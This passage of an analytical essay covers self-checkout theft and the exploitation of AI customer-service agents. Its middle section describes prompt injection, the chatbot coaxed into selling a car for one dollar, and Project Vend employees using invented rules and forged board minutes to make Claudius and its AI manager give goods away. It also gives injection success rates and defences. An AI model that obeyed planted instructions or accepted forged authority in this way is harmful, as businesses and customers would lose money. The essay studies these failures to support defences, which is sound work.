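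If a cashier in the example shop needed one minute for each of the 1,370 purchases a day and was busy 70 per cent of the time, the work would take about 33 cashier hours a day. With one attendant at the self-checkout machines for the 14 hours the shop is open, the machines would save about 19 hours a day, or €102,000 a year. If they added €54,000 a year in losses, they would be well worth keeping. If they added €100,000, they would save almost nothing, and a few repairs would make them lose money. Both loss estimates are reasonable, so a shop that has not measured its own losses can't know whether its machines save money.

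A shop with a tenth of the sales would have only 137 purchases a day at the machines, enough to keep a cashier busy for a little over two hours. Paying somebody to watch the machines for 14 hours would cost far more than the machines saved. They make sense there only if staff watch them while doing other work, which makes theft easy. Small shops with few staff are therefore the most likely to lose money on self-checkout.

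In these sums, a stolen item counts as a loss of its full price, which is correct if the thief would otherwise have paid. If not, the shop loses only what it paid the supplier. Where goods cost the shop 75 cents for every euro of sales, the €100,000 becomes €75,000, or about 14 hours a day.

### Prompts, gates and displays

Shops can also keep the machines and try to reduce the losses. The cheapest method is an on-screen prompt that asks the shopper to check or rescan an item when the machine detects a problem. Shoppers then correct the mistake in more than 80 per cent of cases, so the shop recovers the item without sending anybody over. Some of these shoppers may be thieves, because a thief who realises that the machine has detected the mistake would also correct it.

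A prompt works only if the machine notices the missed scan. Technology for spotting missed scans cut losses by 9 per cent in Hopkins's study, much less than the 80 per cent figure might suggest. It does little about walkaways, where the shopper has scanned everything correctly, and Convenience Store warns that most existing systems are not built to catch them. Screens that show shoppers a live picture of themselves cut losses by 12 per cent. In the example shop, which loses €54,000 a year, that would save about €6,500.

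Exit gates, which open when the shopper scans a receipt, are meant to prevent walkaways. One retailer reported 28 per cent fewer walkaways after installing gates, and said total losses in those shops fell by 30 to 40 basis points over a year. The gates alone are unlikely to explain that fall. In the example shop, 30 basis points is €60,000, while preventing 28 per cent of walkaways would save at most about €20,000. The gates may also have deterred people who meant to leave without going near a till, but it is at least as likely that the retailer put gates in its worst shops, where losses would probably have fallen somewhat anyway.

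Everseen's *Retail Shrink Statistics* reports that more training for supervisors was associated with a 23-basis-point reduction in shrink. Everseen sells cameras for self-checkouts, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the value of people. But the same doubt applies to this figure, because it is as large as the average increase in shrink from the machines themselves.

Checks also create work. A scale that compares the weight of the bag with the weight of the scanned goods raises an alarm whenever the shop's records are out of date. Both companies behind the 0.44 per cent figure had switched theirs off, mainly to reduce alerts. Dremin reports one call for help for every ten purchases at the machines. In the example shop that would be 137 calls a day, and if each takes a minute, the attendant has over two hours less to watch.

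Checking part of a basket can also miss most errors. At five retailers that lend shoppers handheld scanners, staff rechecked a few items from each of 17 million baskets and found mistakes in 2.88 per cent. When one grocery chain rescanned everything in nearly 20,000 randomly chosen baskets, it found mistakes in 43.4 per cent. Differences between the chains may explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it.

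### Retailers that pulled back

Dollar General's withdrawal, described at the start, is the largest. According to Dremin, the company removed self-checkout from the 300 shops with the highest shrink, converted machines in another 9,000 into tills run by employees, and set a five-item limit on the machines that remained self-service. Its chief executive, Todd Vasos, said that the company had relied on self-checkout too much. Its shops are small and have few staff, and the arithmetic above is least favourable in such shops. Five Below, another American discount chain, also moved most of its customers back to tills run by employees in 2024 because of theft.

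Target limited self-checkout to ten items for a different reason. Fortune (2023) reported that it began testing the limit in a handful of shops to shorten waiting times. In 2024 Target extended the limit to nearly all of its 2,000 or so shops. Dremin says that purchases at the machines then went through twice as fast. Smaller baskets would be expected to go through faster, and the figure does not show whether customers as a whole waited less.

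An item limit should also cut losses, because the chance of an error grows with the number of items. In the 2018 study, a shopper with 20 items had a 30 per cent chance of making at least one mistake, calculated from full rechecks of handheld scanning. That implies an error in about 1.8 per cent of items. At that rate, the chance of at least one mistake would be 16 per cent for a basket of 10 items and 59 per cent for a basket of 50. Errors build up in much the same way when an AI agent carries out a job with many steps. Since a limit doesn't make shoppers more accurate with each item, it reduces losses only by sending large baskets to cashiers, who have to be there to take them.

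Booths, a small supermarket chain in northern England, went furthest and removed the machines from 26 of its 28 shops, in response to a customer backlash, according to Fortune. Booths advertises personal service and sells a lot of loose fruit, vegetables and bakery goods that shoppers have to look up on a menu, so the machines suited it badly even without theft. Morrisons, a much larger British chain, took them out of about 20 shops after its chief executive said it had gone "a bit too far". It cited both theft and the annoyance of customers with full trolleys, which fits Huang and Nusrat's finding that self-checkout lowers loyalty mainly for large baskets. At one shop in Yorkshire, customers' and employees' satisfaction scores rose after four staffed tills replaced four machines.

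The American chain Wegmans dropped an app in 2022 that let shoppers scan goods on their own phones, citing losses. Knowledge at Wharton describes this as the end of self-checkout at Wegmans, but Fortune reports that the company kept its self-checkout tills. Scanning while walking round the shop is much riskier than scanning at a fixed machine, because the shopper passes no attendant until the end of the trip. Using the full rechecks, the 2018 study estimated net losses of 4.68 per cent of sales made that way, about ten times the 0.44 per cent it measured for missed scans at fixed machines.

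Walmart decides shop by shop whether to keep self-checkout. In 2023 it removed the machines from three shops in Albuquerque, while adding more elsewhere than it took out. It later removed them from other shops, including one in Shrewsbury, Missouri, and in some shops it reserved them for paying Walmart+ members and its delivery drivers. Restricting the machines to account holders removes the anonymity that makes theft easy and keeps a quick checkout for frequent customers.

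Some evidence suggests that losses fell after these changes. In early 2026 executives at Dollar General, Target, Kroger and TJX, which owns the clothing chain T.J. Maxx, all told investors that lower shrink was helping profits, Everseen reports. Target and TJX said that shrink had returned to its pre-pandemic level. But Kroger had kept its machines and put more staff around them, so removing self-checkout can't be the only explanation. Shoplifting also fell across the United States in 2025, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *NRF Study* (2026), and this would have reduced shrink even at shops that changed nothing. None of the companies has published a comparison of shops that lost their machines with similar shops that kept them, which is needed to separate the effect of removing machines from that of the general fall in shoplifting.

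### Staffing laws

A few lawmakers have tried to set the number of self-checkout attendants. In 2025, Long Beach, California, adopted an ordinance for large grocery shops and pharmacies that lets one employee supervise no more than three self-checkout machines and limits shoppers using them to 15 items. California's legislature considered a similar statewide bill in 2024 but did not pass it.

When the Long Beach rules took effect that September, some supermarkets, including Vons and Pavilions shops, closed their self-checkouts. A retailer might do this because of the cost of extra staff. If the example shop has six machines, the rules require a second attendant, who costs about €77,000 a year and cuts the shop's saving from €102,000 to €25,000. The machines would then be worthwhile only if the second attendant reduced a loss of €54,000 by more than half.

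The shop could instead keep three machines and one attendant. At 10 items a purchase and the shopper's speed assumed earlier, the machines would be in use 91 per cent of the time in an average hour, and the queue at busy times would be very long.

Retailers interviewed for the 2018 study thought the best ratio was one supervisor to five or six machines, so the ordinance requires about twice the staff they favoured. Retailers had an interest in low staffing, but many supervisors with few machines also reported that they could not always cope. A limit on machines per person is imprecise, since the number of alerts also depends on what the shop sells.

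Whether the law creates work depends on how many staffed tills a shop opens after it closes the machines. If the example shop opens enough to serve the same customers, it replaces 14 attendant hours a day with 33 cashier hours. If it opens fewer, customers queue for longer, and some of them will shop outside the city.

### How far retailers have retreated

Despite these withdrawals, more than half of purchases still go through self-checkout in the shops that have it. That figure comes from 39 retailers that agreed to share data on their machines, so it leaves out companies that have given them up. Even so, the machines are spreading in some countries. Dremin reports that the number of German shops with fixed self-checkouts grew by 143 per cent in two years.

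TechSpot reports that 36 per cent of 340 retail operators surveyed for 2026 planned to invest in self-checkout, seven points fewer than a year earlier. It was the only technology in the survey for which the share fell. The fall does not necessarily mean that retailers are abandoning self-checkout, because those that already have enough machines would also have answered no. According to Slawsky (2026), a Coresight Research report based on a survey of 150 American retail executives found self-service expanding well beyond the checkout. Two companies that make the equipment helped produce that report, so, like the retailers' complaints, it is not neutral.

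Shoppers have mixed feelings about self-checkout. In the British survey described by The Hoot Leeds, 54.2 per cent preferred it and 29.8 per cent preferred a staffed till. The backlash at Booths is consistent with this, since its customers buy more goods that are awkward to scan.

The change is mostly in which purchases go to machines and which to cashiers. Machines handle 54 per cent of purchases but 41 per cent of sales by value, so the average purchase at a machine is worth about 59 per cent of one at a staffed till. Item limits widen that difference, and removing machines from the shops with the worst losses leaves them in shops where losses are lower. Cashiers still handle full trolleys, and the attendants' jobs remain.

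A company can also stop adding machines without removing any. Asda, the British supermarket, said it had reached the limit of what it could do with self-checkout. It kept its machines and spent £30 million on more staff hours at its existing tills.

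## How people exploit AI agents that deal with the public

A self-checkout only adds up what shoppers scan, so a dishonest shopper has to hide something from it. An AI agent in customer service may be able to lower a price, pay a refund or restore access to an account. A dishonest customer only has to get the agent to approve something it shouldn't, and the loss appears in the company's records as an ordinary transaction.

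Customers can also keep trying. A clerk who has just refused a refund will remember the caller ten minutes later, but many agents start each conversation with no memory of earlier ones. If a trick works once in 200 attempts on average, someone who tries it 200 times has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

### False claims, planted instructions and loose rules

Some customers lie to the agent, claiming that a parcel never arrived or that a manager has already agreed to a discount. Con artists also do this to human staff, and it works in both cases because the listener acts on a claim without checking it.

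In a prompt injection, someone writes an instruction into the material a language model is working on, and the model follows it. This works because the model takes in its operator's instructions and that material as one run of text and can't reliably tell them apart. A customer can type the instruction into the chat, which is a direct injection, or someone can plant it in an email, web page or product review that the agent reads, which is an indirect injection. In an indirect injection, the attacker may never talk to the agent, and the victim may be the customer it is serving.

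A customer can also profit from an agent that follows its rules correctly. If a shop gives new customers 20 per cent off, someone can open a new account for every order, and the agent will correctly apply the discount each time. A more suspicious agent would catch more lies but would not prevent this, because the fault is in the discount rule.

### A one-dollar car and 18,000 cups of water

In December 2023 a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, had a chatbot based on ChatGPT on its website. Chris Bakke, a technology executive, instructed it to agree with anything the customer said and to call every reply a legally binding offer. He then offered one dollar for a new Tahoe, an SUV worth tens of thousands of dollars, and the chatbot accepted. The dealer sold no car at that price and took the chatbot down. The prank did the dealer little harm because the chatbot could only write messages.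 If it had been able to enter orders and take payment, the dealer would have had to undo a sale.

Current models resist this kind of direct injection much better. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 per cent of direct attacks in August 2026. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI put the figure for GPT-6 Sol at 0.01 per cent in October.

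In the best-known drive-through prank, shown in a 2025 video, a man ordered 18,000 cups of water from Taco Bell's voice system, which then appeared to crash. Taco Bell had the system in more than 500 restaurants. The prank caused little more than lost time and some embarrassment, but the company said it would advise staff on when to take over the ordering themselves. That puts a person back in the process, though a limit on quantities would have stopped this prank without affecting genuine orders.

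### Anthropic's shop

Neither company had let its software control much of value. Anthropic did so on a small scale in 2025, when it put its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a shop in its San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office chat system, while staff from a partner company, Andon Labs, filled the fridge.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a shop run by an AI agent, Claudius, that lost money in its first month. Employees talked Claudius into giving them discount codes and free goods, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. It quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, and it took its worst loss when it bought many of them to sell for less than it had paid. It also offered a 25 per cent discount to Anthropic employees, who made up about 99 per cent of its customers. When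 one of them questioned this, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

For a second phase, Anthropic switched to newer models and changed the shop's procedures. Weeks with losses then largely disappeared, according to its second *Project Vend* report (2025). Several of the changes were ordinary software features. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for each item, and it could send payment links to collect money before ordering. Its instructions also required it to research the price and delivery time before quoting either, which Anthropic counts among the most effective changes. A person still approved every purchase, because Claudius had no access to payments.

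Anthropic also added an AI manager, Seymour Cash, which had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half. But Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop the full price instead of part of it. Cash turned down over 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many. Anthropic attributes this to Cash running on the same model as Claudius and having the same weaknesses.

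Employees still found ways to exploit the agents. Some tried to buy gold bars below the market price. One persuaded Claudius, without any evidence, that a whole department had voted for a colleague's choice of name for the new manager. Claudius then announced that the colleague was the chief executive, and the people running the project had to reverse the decision. Another employee agreed on a price for onions to be delivered in January, and both agents were ready to go ahead until a colleague told them that American law has banned onion futures since 1958.

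Late in 2025 Anthropic let the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom try both versions, and the result was worse. In Joanna Stern's account, which To Vima reprinted, nearly 70 journalists had access to the agent, Claudius. One of them made up a company compliance rule and told Claudius to stop charging, and every price fell to zero. Claudius also bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, which it gave away, and ended up more than $1,000 in the red. The newer version, with Cash in charge, refused such requests for a while. Then a reporter produced forged board minutes that suspended Cash's powers. Cash accepted them, and everything was free again.

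Anthropic and Andon Labs thought the agent might have lost track of its instructions as the conversations piled up, and said it had fewer safeguards than the models Anthropic sells. The testers were also unusual because they had nothing to lose and could send 140 messages for a single joke. Ordinary customers have less patience, but they would have a financial motive because they could keep items like the PlayStation.

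By June 2026 the forgeries had become less effective. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a test in which about 25 *Fortune* journalists tried to mislead a newer Andon Labs agent. The agent rejected a fake letter on a hotel's letterhead, but it recorded purchases it had not made when it received dozens of requests at once. Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, said he doubted that people could run the vending machine much better than AI.

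By April 2026 Andon Labs had also opened a San Francisco shop, Andon Market, where an AI agent sets prices and hires staff. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that human attendants greeted customers and restocked shelves. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), a repost of an SFGate article from September, describes the shop as having no customers and losing money fast, which suggests that running a business takes more than resisting tricks.

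### How often customers talk agents round

Controlled tests are more useful than Project Vend's anecdotes for judging current agents. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI models as customer service agents for an imaginary retailer, with a written policy, a database and 33 tools. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the six, also played customers who wanted something the policy forbade, such as a refund to a new gift card without the required approval. The simulated customers could not see the policy, but each had a cover story and changed tactics when the agent resisted.

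The agents' failure rates in these conversations ranged from 28 per cent (Claude Opus 4.8) to 48 per cent (Mistral Large 3). When the simulated customers had the same goals but no prepared story or tactics, the range was 12 to 29 per cent. It rose to between 42 and 66 per cent when the customer first made a harmless, unrelated request, such as naming somebody to collect an order. Longer conversations did not account for the whole increase, and repeating the full policy just before the attack made almost no difference for the two models tested that way.

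These failures include cases where the customer gave up on the fraud and asked for something the policy allowed, but the agent did not provide it. Hashemi Rad and colleagues did not give the same tasks to human staff, who also fall for convincing stories. The rates are therefore better for comparing agents and defences than for predicting what a shop would lose.

### Injection rates

In a public contest with $40,000 in prizes, 464 people tried to plant instructions in material that AI agents would read. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues report about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). An attack usually succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and left no sign of it in its reply to the user. In one scenario, text in a marketing email had to make an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read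 and leave it out of its summary. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

AI companies also publish their own tests of newer models, usually with automated attackers.

| Agent | Test | Share of indirect attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 13 models, late 2025 generation | Public contest | 0.5–8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | 2.87% |
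| Claude Opus 4.8 in a web browser, no added safeguards | Anthropic | 31.5% |
| The same agent with safeguards | Anthropic | 0.5% |

The Claude figures come from VentureBeat's *Anthropic's browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*. The attacks and settings differ, so the figures don't mean that Opus 4.8 is eight times as easy to fool as GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic says a later model, Mythos 5, had the best result so far on an injection benchmark from Gray Swan, the company that led the contest.

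Attacks were easier in the contest than they would be in practice, because participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Even so, if an agent reads 10,000 emails a day and 20 of them contain an attack that works 3 per cent of the time, it will do something harmful about every other day.

### Refund fraud

Most of the money at stake for retailers is in refunds. Practical Ecommerce cites industry estimates that American retailers took back $849.9 billion of goods in 2025 and that about 9 per cent of returns were fraudulent, which would be about $76 billion if those returns were of average value. Online sellers usually decide refund claims without seeing the goods, and a customer can now use AI to fake a photograph of damage. PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Damage Claims Trigger Retail Crackdown on Return Fraud* describes how Scott Tannen of the bedding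 company Boll & Branch noticed that the tear in a customer's photograph did not look like torn cotton. The Paypers reports that in a 2026 survey by a fraud-prevention company, merchants for the first time ranked refund abuse above fraudulent chargebacks (in which a customer gets the bank to reverse a card payment).

None of these figures separates the claims that an AI agent decided from those that went to staff, so they do not show that agents are easier to defraud. A forged photograph can fool a clerk too, but if an agent pays every plausible claim within seconds, nobody like Tannen looks at the photograph.

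### How it differs from theft at a till

Somebody who learns how to cheat a self-checkout can tell others, but each person still has to go to a shop and carry the goods out. A text attack on an AI agent is easier to reuse because anyone can copy it. In the contest, one template with small changes worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Of the attacks that Dziemian and colleagues selected for retesting, only 44 had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model. Those 44 worked 44 to 81 per cent of the time on each of the other models. A company that runs the same agent in every branch has the same weakness in all of them, but it can also repair them all at once, which is harder with tills. A copied attack also doesn't always work twice, even on the same model.

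Exploiting an agent leaves better evidence than stealing at a till, if anyone looks at it. The agent's conversations and actions leave a written record, whereas unpaid goods show up as a gap in a stock count months later. But a successful lie reads like an ordinary complaint followed by an ordinary refund. Indirect injection is harder for the customer to spot, because the agent's reply may give no hint of what it did.

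Retailers struggle to tell theft from honest scanning mistakes, and they have the same problem with false refund claims. A customer whose sheets are torn and one who forged a photograph of torn sheets send the company much the same message. Planted instructions are easier to judge, because people rarely write commands to an AI model into a product review by accident, so a company can block them with little risk of offending an honest customer.

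The largest possible loss depends on what the agent is allowed to do. A shopper who walks away from a till without paying costs the shop €88 on average, and even a determined thief can take only what fits in a trolley. An agent that can change prices can lose money on every customer at once, as happened in the newsroom when a rule invented by one journalist made everything in the machine free. If an agent can reset passwords, a single mistake could give an attacker access to everything in an account.

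### Spending limits, approval and identity checks

A spending limit sets the most an agent can give away without permission. Suppose a retailer gets 10,000 refund requests a week, and staff spend five minutes on each one above the limit. If 500 accounts copy a trick that always works and each claims the maximum the agent can pay, the retailer loses 500 times the limit. A lower limit reduces that loss but can leave staff with more requests to review.

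| Agent may pay alone | Requests for staff | Staff hours a week | Loss from 500 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $25 | 4,000 | 333 | $12,500 |
| Up to $100 | 1,000 | 83 | $50,000 |
| Up to $500 | 50 | 4 | $250,000 |

At $20 an hour, lowering the limit from $500 to $100 costs about $1,580 a week in wages and saves $200,000 each time such a trick spreads, so it pays for itself if that happens more than once every two and a half years. Lowering the limit again, to $25, costs another $5,000 a week and saves only $37,500 each time, so it is worthwhile only if a trick spreads at least once every seven weeks or so.

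The limit has to apply to totals as well as to single payments. According to Briefly's *Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine*, Claudius had $1,000 in the newsroom test and could place orders of up to $80 by itself. Thirteen such orders would have emptied the account, and the order limit did not stop it from setting prices to zero. A retailer could cap refunds per customer and pause automatic refunds when the day's total is far above normal, which would require staff only on those days.

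Separate approval means that someone or something other than the agent has to agree. When a person approves, as with Claudius's purchases, the company pays for human review every time. An AI supervisor costs less, but a story that fools the agent may also fool the supervisor, as the forged board minutes did. An ordinary program can't be persuaded, but it can check only what someone has programmed it to check.

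Identity checks stop people from claiming on other customers' accounts and make it harder to open hundreds of accounts, but they don't help when a customer lies about an order they did place. NHIMG, an industry site, recommends comparing each claim with the customer's delivery records, past returns, device and address, asking for more proof when the claim is large, and sending repeated claims to fraud staff. Software can do nearly all of this. Staff step in when an honest customer has lost the phone that would prove who they are.

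### Whether software can do it alone

Software could have prevented many of the losses and pranks in this section without human judgement. A checkout program that blocked sales below cost would have stopped the free snacks and the cheap tungsten, whatever anyone had told Claudius. To defend against injection, Dziemian and colleagues also recommend limiting what the agent can do and keeping text from strangers away from the part of the system that decides on actions. Anthropic's browser results suggest that software safeguards can block nearly all the attacks in a given test, but they may do worse against new attacks, since attackers have got past defences that earlier tests had scored as perfect.

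The case for using software alone is strong when the company already holds the facts needed to decide, such as what an item cost or whether the customer has already had a refund, but much weaker when the decision depends on something only the customer knows. In TACT-Bench, fixed checks on the agent's actions reduced the average failure rate from 39 to 31 per cent. An AI checker that also read the conversation reduced it to 30 per cent, but made the two best-known agents, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, slightly worse at combining refusals with help for honest customers. Agents also failed if they did not complete the permitted request, so the checks may have stopped a larger share of the forbidden actions than these averages imply.

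A company can avoid using staff if its software refuses every claim it can't verify. If 9 per cent of the 1,000 weekly claims over $100 in the example above are fraudulent, the same share as for American returns in general, refusing them all would stop 90 frauds but turn away 910 honest customers. Merchants seem to be aware of this risk. In the survey that The Paypers describes, 29 per cent said fear of inconveniencing customers kept them from adopting stronger controls, and 22 per cent blamed the budget. Having staff review the 1,000 claims would cost about $1,670 a week, which they would earn back by catching one fraud in five.

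## Customer trust and the wish for a human

If a machine misleads or annoys customers, they can avoid it next time, insist on a person, or take their business elsewhere. Each of these costs the company money, and the first two also reduce the labour the machine saves.

### What distrust costs

The research firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March. Only 7 per cent had used a company's chatbot the last time they needed help, although 49 per cent said they would have been willing to if the company had provided one. The gap overstates their reluctance, because some companies presumably had not.

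When customers avoid a chatbot, they limit how much staff time it can save, however good it is. A chatbot that can settle 80 per cent of the enquiries it receives saves 80 per cent of staff time if every customer uses it, 40 per cent if half do, and less than 6 per cent if 7 per cent do.

Only 27 per cent of the customers said they would try a chatbot again after a bad experience. If a chatbot fails 30 per cent of its users each time they all need help, and 73 per cent of those never come back, it loses 22 per cent of its users each time and has fewer than half left after the third. A chatbot that fails 10 per cent would still have about 80 per cent of its users at that point. People may be more forgiving in practice than they say in surveys, but a company that launches a poor chatbot and improves it later may find that many customers have stopped trying it.

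Customers who leave altogether are harder to count. A cashier who asks shoppers whether they found everything they wanted hears some of their complaints. Santiago Gallino told Knowledge at Wharton that a shop loses this information when it moves shoppers to self-checkout.

### Dislike of machines and dislike of failure

People who avoid a company's chatbot don't necessarily dislike AI. Gartner found that customers were about three times as likely to have used an outside AI tool for their latest problem as to have used the company's own chatbot.

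Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025), in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, tried to separate the two kinds of dislike. They first asked 400 people about a recent request for help. Chatbots had resolved 34 to 42 per cent of the requests and live agents 79 to 87 per cent, so it was reasonable to expect a chatbot to fail. The chatbots' advantage was speed. More than three-quarters of their users waited less than a minute, compared with a third or fewer of those who wanted a live agent.

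In the experiments that followed, participants chose between waiting for a server who always solved the problem and going straight to one who might fail and send them to a queue. Their choices determined how long they actually had to wait for their payment. Let *W* be the wait for a person, *b* the time spent with the chatbot, *f* the chance that it fails and *V* the wait for a person after that. The chatbot is quicker on average when

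*b* + *fV* < *W*

If the queue for a human takes 10 minutes and a 2-minute chatbot fails 60 per cent of the time, customers who try the chatbot first take 8 minutes on average. But the six in ten it fails must then join the queue, and they take 12 minutes.

Participants chose the uncertain route much less often than the averages justified, even when nothing on the screen indicated that one server was a machine. Kagan and colleagues call this "gatekeeper aversion" and attribute it to a dislike of unpredictable waits and of transfers. Labelling one route a chatbot made no measurable difference when the two routes performed identically, but it put people off further when the waits were long, so dislike of machines seems to make an existing reluctance worse.

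If so, a company can persuade more customers to use the chatbot by changing the queue. In the example, if people whom the chatbot has failed wait 5 minutes instead of 10, the average time for chatbot users falls to 5 minutes. Even those it failed finish in 7 minutes, sooner than if they had queued for a person from the start. Participants also used the chatbot more when they saw the average total time for each route. Telling them what the chatbot could handle helped only when the waits were short. Kagan and colleagues estimate that such changes could cut staffing costs by up to 19.7 per cent in moderately busy systems.

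### What people do after seeing a machine err

The best-known evidence that people judge machines harshly is *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In the first of its five studies, 361 people acted as a business school's admissions officer and predicted how well real students had done. Some first saw 15 predictions by a statistical model with the true results, some made 15 predictions themselves, some did both and some did neither. They then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would decide a cash bonus.

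People who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it, although it was more accurate than they were. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both the model's predictions and the human ones. The model did better for 610 of them, yet the people who saw both were among the least likely to choose it. In a task about airline passengers, people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's, yet they still turned away from it. The pattern also held when the alternative was a stranger's predictions, so vanity can't be the whole explanation.

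Expectations may be part of the explanation. Before seeing any results, one group guessed that the model would rank 30 of the 50 American states exactly right, but it got only 6. They also overestimated themselves, guessing 17 when people got about 2. But seeing the model's mistakes lowered confidence in the model every time, while seeing a person's mistakes did not consistently lower confidence in the person.

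A statistical forecast is very different from a refund conversation, and Kagan and colleagues did not find that chatbots' errors counted for more than people's. Other research also finds no general dislike of machines. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement. This is compatible with Dietvorst and colleagues' findings, since their participants also had more confidence in the model than in people until they saw it err. Dietvorst's later paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its answers even slightly.

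### When customers know it is a machine

Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) found a different result for sales calls in *Machines vs. Humans*. They randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to a call from a person or a bot. When the bot did not identify itself, it sold as much as proficient staff and four times as much as inexperienced staff. Telling customers at the start that the caller was a bot reduced purchases by more than 79.7 per cent. Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

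The bot was equally capable in both cases, so this is the clearest evidence that some people dislike machines as such. But the evidence comes from unsolicited calls, which people are glad to have an excuse to end, and the penalty was smaller for customers who already had experience with AI.

In debt collection, the harm can last. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, studied a Chinese lender that randomly assigned late borrowers to AI callers for the first five days or to human callers from the start. By day 5, the AI had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue money. After people took over, the gap shrank to 0.8 points by day 30, but it barely narrowed further over the next eleven months. Borrowers first called by AI were also 1 to 2 points more likely to pay late in each of the following twelve months. A weak start by an inexperienced human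 caller, by contrast, made no difference after a few days.

People called these borrowers more often than the AI did, which may explain some of the initial gap. The AI also dates from around 2021 and was much less capable than current systems. However, a better voice may not solve the whole problem, since borrowers who promised an AI they would pay were less likely to do so than those who promised a person.

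The newest trial is much more favourable to AI. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports on a sales agent that introduced itself as an AI shopping assistant, which 100 websites tested between May and September 2026. On the 20 sites with staffed live chat, 11.26 per cent of the people who talked to the agent bought something or took a similar step, compared with 11.20 per cent of those who talked to staff. Each conversation with the agent cost 1.8 per cent as much as one with staff.

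Tannenbaum works for the company that sells the agent. The comparison with staff also covers only visitors who started talking, so it would miss anyone who saw the word "AI" and closed the window. A second comparison includes those people, and the agent raised revenue per visitor by 10 per cent, but only relative to having no agent. Still, a disclosed AI that sells as well as staff is far from an 80 per cent drop. AI has improved since 2019, and visitors to a website come to shop, while the people who received the sales calls had not asked for them.

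Since August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI. It does not require companies to disclose when the AI is trying to persuade them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment run the week before the requirement took effect, found that a chatbot persuaded people less when they learned that it was trying to do so.

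Some customers now suspect human staff of being AI. *Are you an AI?* (2026) examines a crisis counselling service where the share of conversations in which clients suspected this rose from 0.8 per cent in June 2024 to 2.6 per cent in March 2025. In 1,157 such conversations, 250 clients explicitly wanted a human and two preferred an AI. Repetitive or impersonal replies often prompted the suspicion, so staff who have to follow scripts may also have to spend time proving that they are human.

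### Handing over before the customer is angry

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, measured what customers of Taobao, the Chinese shopping site, thought of an AI agent supervised by a person. In August 2024, Taobao's owner, Alibaba, randomly chose 302 of 647 service workers to supervise the agent on simple enquiries while handling other enquiries themselves. The agent's chats were 16.8 per cent shorter than similar chats with the workers who were not chosen. Customers came back with the same problem about as often, but rated the service 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale.

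The researchers then compared the agent's chats with matched chats that a person had handled from the start.

| What happened in the agent's chat | Share of chats | Length | Customer rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem was beyond the agent and software called a worker | 44.1% | 19.1% longer | No measurable change |
| The customer was frustrated and software called a worker | 8.6% | 40.8% longer | 0.93 lower |
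| The worker chose to step in | 12.3% | 9.5% longer | 0.52 lower |
| The agent finished alone | 35.0% | 64.6% shorter | 0.86 lower |

The second row shows the problems with a late handover. Staff took over only after the customer had become frustrated, and then sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions than in other handovers. Wang and colleagues think the staff saw little chance of rescuing the conversation. These customers were also 6 percentage points more likely to contact Taobao again about the same problem, which creates more work.

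The drop in ratings in the last row is harder to fix with better escalation. No handover went wrong in these chats, and customers were no more likely to return with the same problem, yet they gave much lower ratings. If customers in each row were equally likely to leave a rating, these chats account for about two-thirds of the overall drop. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to how the agent communicates, but a general dislike of machines would produce the same result.

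A company could accept lower ratings in exchange for chats that take a third of the time. The workers in the experiment also gave more attention to their other customers, whose ratings rose by 0.09 points. Since the agent handled only about 6 per cent of the chats, ratings across all chats did not measurably change. They would be more likely to change if the agent handled most of the chats.

### Loyalty at the till

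Huang and Nusrat found that self-checkout lowers loyalty unless shoppers see the work as rewarding, which suggests that the effort required of shoppers matters more than the machine itself. *Relying on self-checkouts could hurt customer loyalty, study finds* reports that staffed tills did more for loyalty than self-checkout, with moderate as well as large baskets.

Even a small loss of loyalty could cost more than the wages saved. In the earlier example of a 30-item basket, self-checkout saved 1.3 minutes of staff time. At $18 an hour, that is 39 cents a trip, or about $20 a year for a weekly shopper. If that shopper spends $100 a week and the shop keeps $25 of it after paying for the goods, losing them costs the shop $1,300 a year. Self-checkout would lose the shop money if it drove away one such shopper in 65. Huang and Nusrat mostly asked people to imagine a shopping trip, so their results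 do not show whether that many would leave.

### How wariness fades

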